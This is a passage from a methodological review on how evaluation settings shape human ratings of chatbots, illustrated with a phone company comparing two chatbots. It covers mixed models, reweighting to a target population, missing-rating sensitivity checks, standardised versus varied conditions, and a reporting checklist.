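*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) uses a model of this form for scores of simulated counselling sessions. The model includes an interaction between the type of evaluator and the AI counsellor, with random effects for evaluator and transcript. The researchers tested the interaction by comparing the full model with one that left it out. The phone company needs the same model with the setting in place of the type of evaluator.

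The model should also let the difference between the chatbots vary by evaluator, which statisticians call a random slope. Without a random slope, a difference can look significant even though it depends on who did the rating, as in Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) fitted models with random slopes for both workers and texts to existing ratings, then used them to simulate studies of different sizes. The company could plan a bridging study in the same way.

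With live data, the company cannot tell leniency from chance when a customer gives only one rating. It can add recorded conditions, such as the device, to the model and let the device's effect differ between chatbots. If β₃ then shrinks towards zero, small screens may explain why the ranking changed, though this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give because customers choose their own devices.

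Researchers usually model the odds of yes-or-no outcomes, which can create an apparent interaction even when success rates rise by the same number of points. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while a rise from 85% to 95% multiplies them by about 3.4. The company should convert the results back into success rates before it decides.

### Reweighting to the target population

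If the evaluators differ from the customers in known ways, researchers can average the results within each group and weight the groups by their share of the customers:

*adjusted result = sum over groups of (group's share of customers × result in that group)*

In this invented example, most of the testers are young but most of the customers are not.

| Age | Share of testers | Share of customers | A's lead over B |
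|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 25% | 0.4 |
| 35–54 | 30% | 35% | 0.0 |
| 55 and over | 10% | 40% | −0.4 |

*Unadjusted: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.0 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.20*

*Adjusted: 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.0 + 0.40 × (−0.4) = −0.06*

Chatbot A leads among the testers, but the chatbots are about equal once the results are adjusted to match the customers' ages. The adjustment makes the result less precise. With 400 testers, the 40 oldest determine 40% of the adjusted result. That result is about as precise as one from 190 testers with the same mix of ages as the customers.

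Age made a real difference in the comparison of 28 models by Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific. One Mistral model ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The researchers estimated an adjustment to each model's score for every group, then weighted the adjustments by census shares:

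*population score = baseline score + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3*

Estimating all the groups together makes the results for small groups more stable. But the weights correct only for age, ethnicity and politics, and only in two countries. All the participants came from a paid research site, so people who would never join one are still unrepresented.

Reweighting fails altogether for a group that nobody observed. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, illustrate this with a trial of text messages offering tests for sexually transmitted infections. They removed the women from the trial's data, then tried to predict results for a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered a home kit got tested, compared with 21% of those offered a walk-in appointment. Ignoring age, the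 effect at the clinic is:

*0.43 × 32 points + 0.57 × (effect among women)*

The data contain no information about the second part. The overall effect would be about 14 points if the effect among women were zero, and 32 if it were the same as among men.

Zivich and colleagues consider three responses. Researchers can limit the conclusion to men, which leaves the clinic's question unanswered. They can ignore gender, which assumes that the women would respond as the men did. Or they can use outside knowledge to give a range of plausible values for the women, which Zivich and colleagues prefer. The real trial had included women, so the team could check the answers. Only the third approach came close, and it did so when the outside knowledge was good, which can't be guaranteed in practice. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) similarly estimates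 results directly for well-represented people and varies an assumption about the rest.

The same problem arises with behaviour. A company can give more weight to testers who give up on a chatbot, but if testers are paid to stay and none gives up, it can't use weighting to learn what happens when customers give up.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, respond to concerns like Liao and Xiao's by correcting unrepresentative ratings statistically. They train a model to predict human ratings, partly from the scores of a language model playing different kinds of rater. Their estimate is:

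*average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (actual − predicted) for the human ratings*

The second part corrects the predictions where they differ from what people said. The method works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. Guerdan and colleagues tested it on data they had biased themselves, and it gave more trustworthy margins of error than existing methods.

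Reweighting can correct for who the evaluators are and which texts they see, but it still assumes that the same kind of person would give the same text the same rating in both settings. It therefore leaves out the effect of setting that matters most here, which is that the situation itself may change people's judgement. A 60-year-old tester with an invented bill and a 60-year-old customer with a real one may match on every recorded characteristic and still react differently. Only a bridging study can check for this effect.

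### Checking the effect of missing ratings

Guerdan and colleagues also divide each rating's weight by the chance that a user like the rater would leave one. If 48% of unsuccessful users leave a rating, each of their ratings counts about 2.1 times. Like the adjustment to the GIVE-1 ratings, this assumes that users who left no rating resemble those who did. A sensitivity check shows how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the decision.

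Suppose 60% of A's customers give ratings, with an average of 4.2, and 80% of B's do, with an average of 4.0. If silent customers would have rated their chatbot *d* points lower than the others did, the full averages are:

*A: 4.2 − 0.4 × d*

*B: 4.0 − 0.2 × d*

A's lead is 0.2 − 0.2 × *d*, so it disappears when *d* reaches 1. The company then has to judge whether a one-point difference is plausible. It could phone a random sample of silent customers, though some won't answer.

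Customers who gave no rating may also differ between the chatbots. If those who used A would have rated it 1 point lower than its raters did, and those who used B only 0.5 points lower, the averages would be 3.8 for A and 3.9 for B, putting B ahead. The company should therefore vary the two assumptions separately and report which combinations change the ranking.

### Standardising conditions or varying them

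Researchers disagree about whether to hold conditions constant or vary them on purpose. Constant conditions let a smaller study detect a given difference, but the result may not carry over to other conditions. The clearest experiments on this come from animal research.

Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, describe the "standardization fallacy", in which researchers make results more consistent by narrowing the conditions and so learn less about other conditions. They cite a 1999 study in which three laboratories tested mice under closely matched conditions and still got strikingly different results. In their own study, three laboratories ran three insect experiments using shared protocols. Of the repeats, 83% statistically confirmed the expected effect, but only 66% matched its size.

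Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, compared the two strategies. Six laboratories each tested two strains of mice twice. In the standardised version, the mice were the same age and had the same nesting material. In the varied version, they were either 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or a climbing structure, in all four combinations. An earlier experiment had found almost perfect agreement between repeats when two conditions varied. With six laboratories, variation tended to improve agreement, but too little to offset the large differences between laboratories.

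Varying two convenient conditions may therefore miss the ones that matter, such as who runs the study. *Description, prediction and causation* describes a more ambitious proposal called "radical randomization", in which researchers run many tiny experiments with different materials or settings and analyse them together in a multilevel model, a type of mixed model. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* used a simpler version with people. The researchers worked at three sites, varied the instructions and the material, and checked whether the site changed the results.

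None of these studies evaluated generated text, but people's ratings also depend on their surroundings. For the phone company, the best compromise is to standardise things that customers never experience, such as the supervisor's explanation, and vary things that they do experience, such as the device and the type of billing problem. The company should test both chatbots equally often in every combination of device and problem. With two devices and two types of problem, all the ratings still contribute to the average difference between the chatbots, so the company loses little precision. The difference within any one combination has about twice the standard error of the average difference, because it uses a quarter of the data.

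### What to report about the setting

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own situation only if researchers describe the setting. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 recent papers on longer generated texts against 20 reporting criteria. Only around half included the evaluators' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to rate, even though the team gave credit for any information at all. Belz and Thomson's datasheet covers most of the first five items below, and the remaining items come from the problems with comparing settings.

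- Where evaluators worked, which conditions were the same for everyone, and how the others varied
- What training and practice they had, and whether they could ask questions
- What they saw while judging, including labels, source texts and other systems' outputs
- When they worked, any time limits, and whether they had to finish in one sitting
- Who they were, how the researchers recruited them, and what they earned
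- Whether they had a problem of their own or one the researchers supplied
- Which version of each system they used, on which dates, and through which website or programming interface
- How the researchers divided systems among evaluators, devices, days and sites
- How many people started, left early and gave ratings, separately for each system
- The difference between systems in each setting, with its uncertainty and any weights or adjustments
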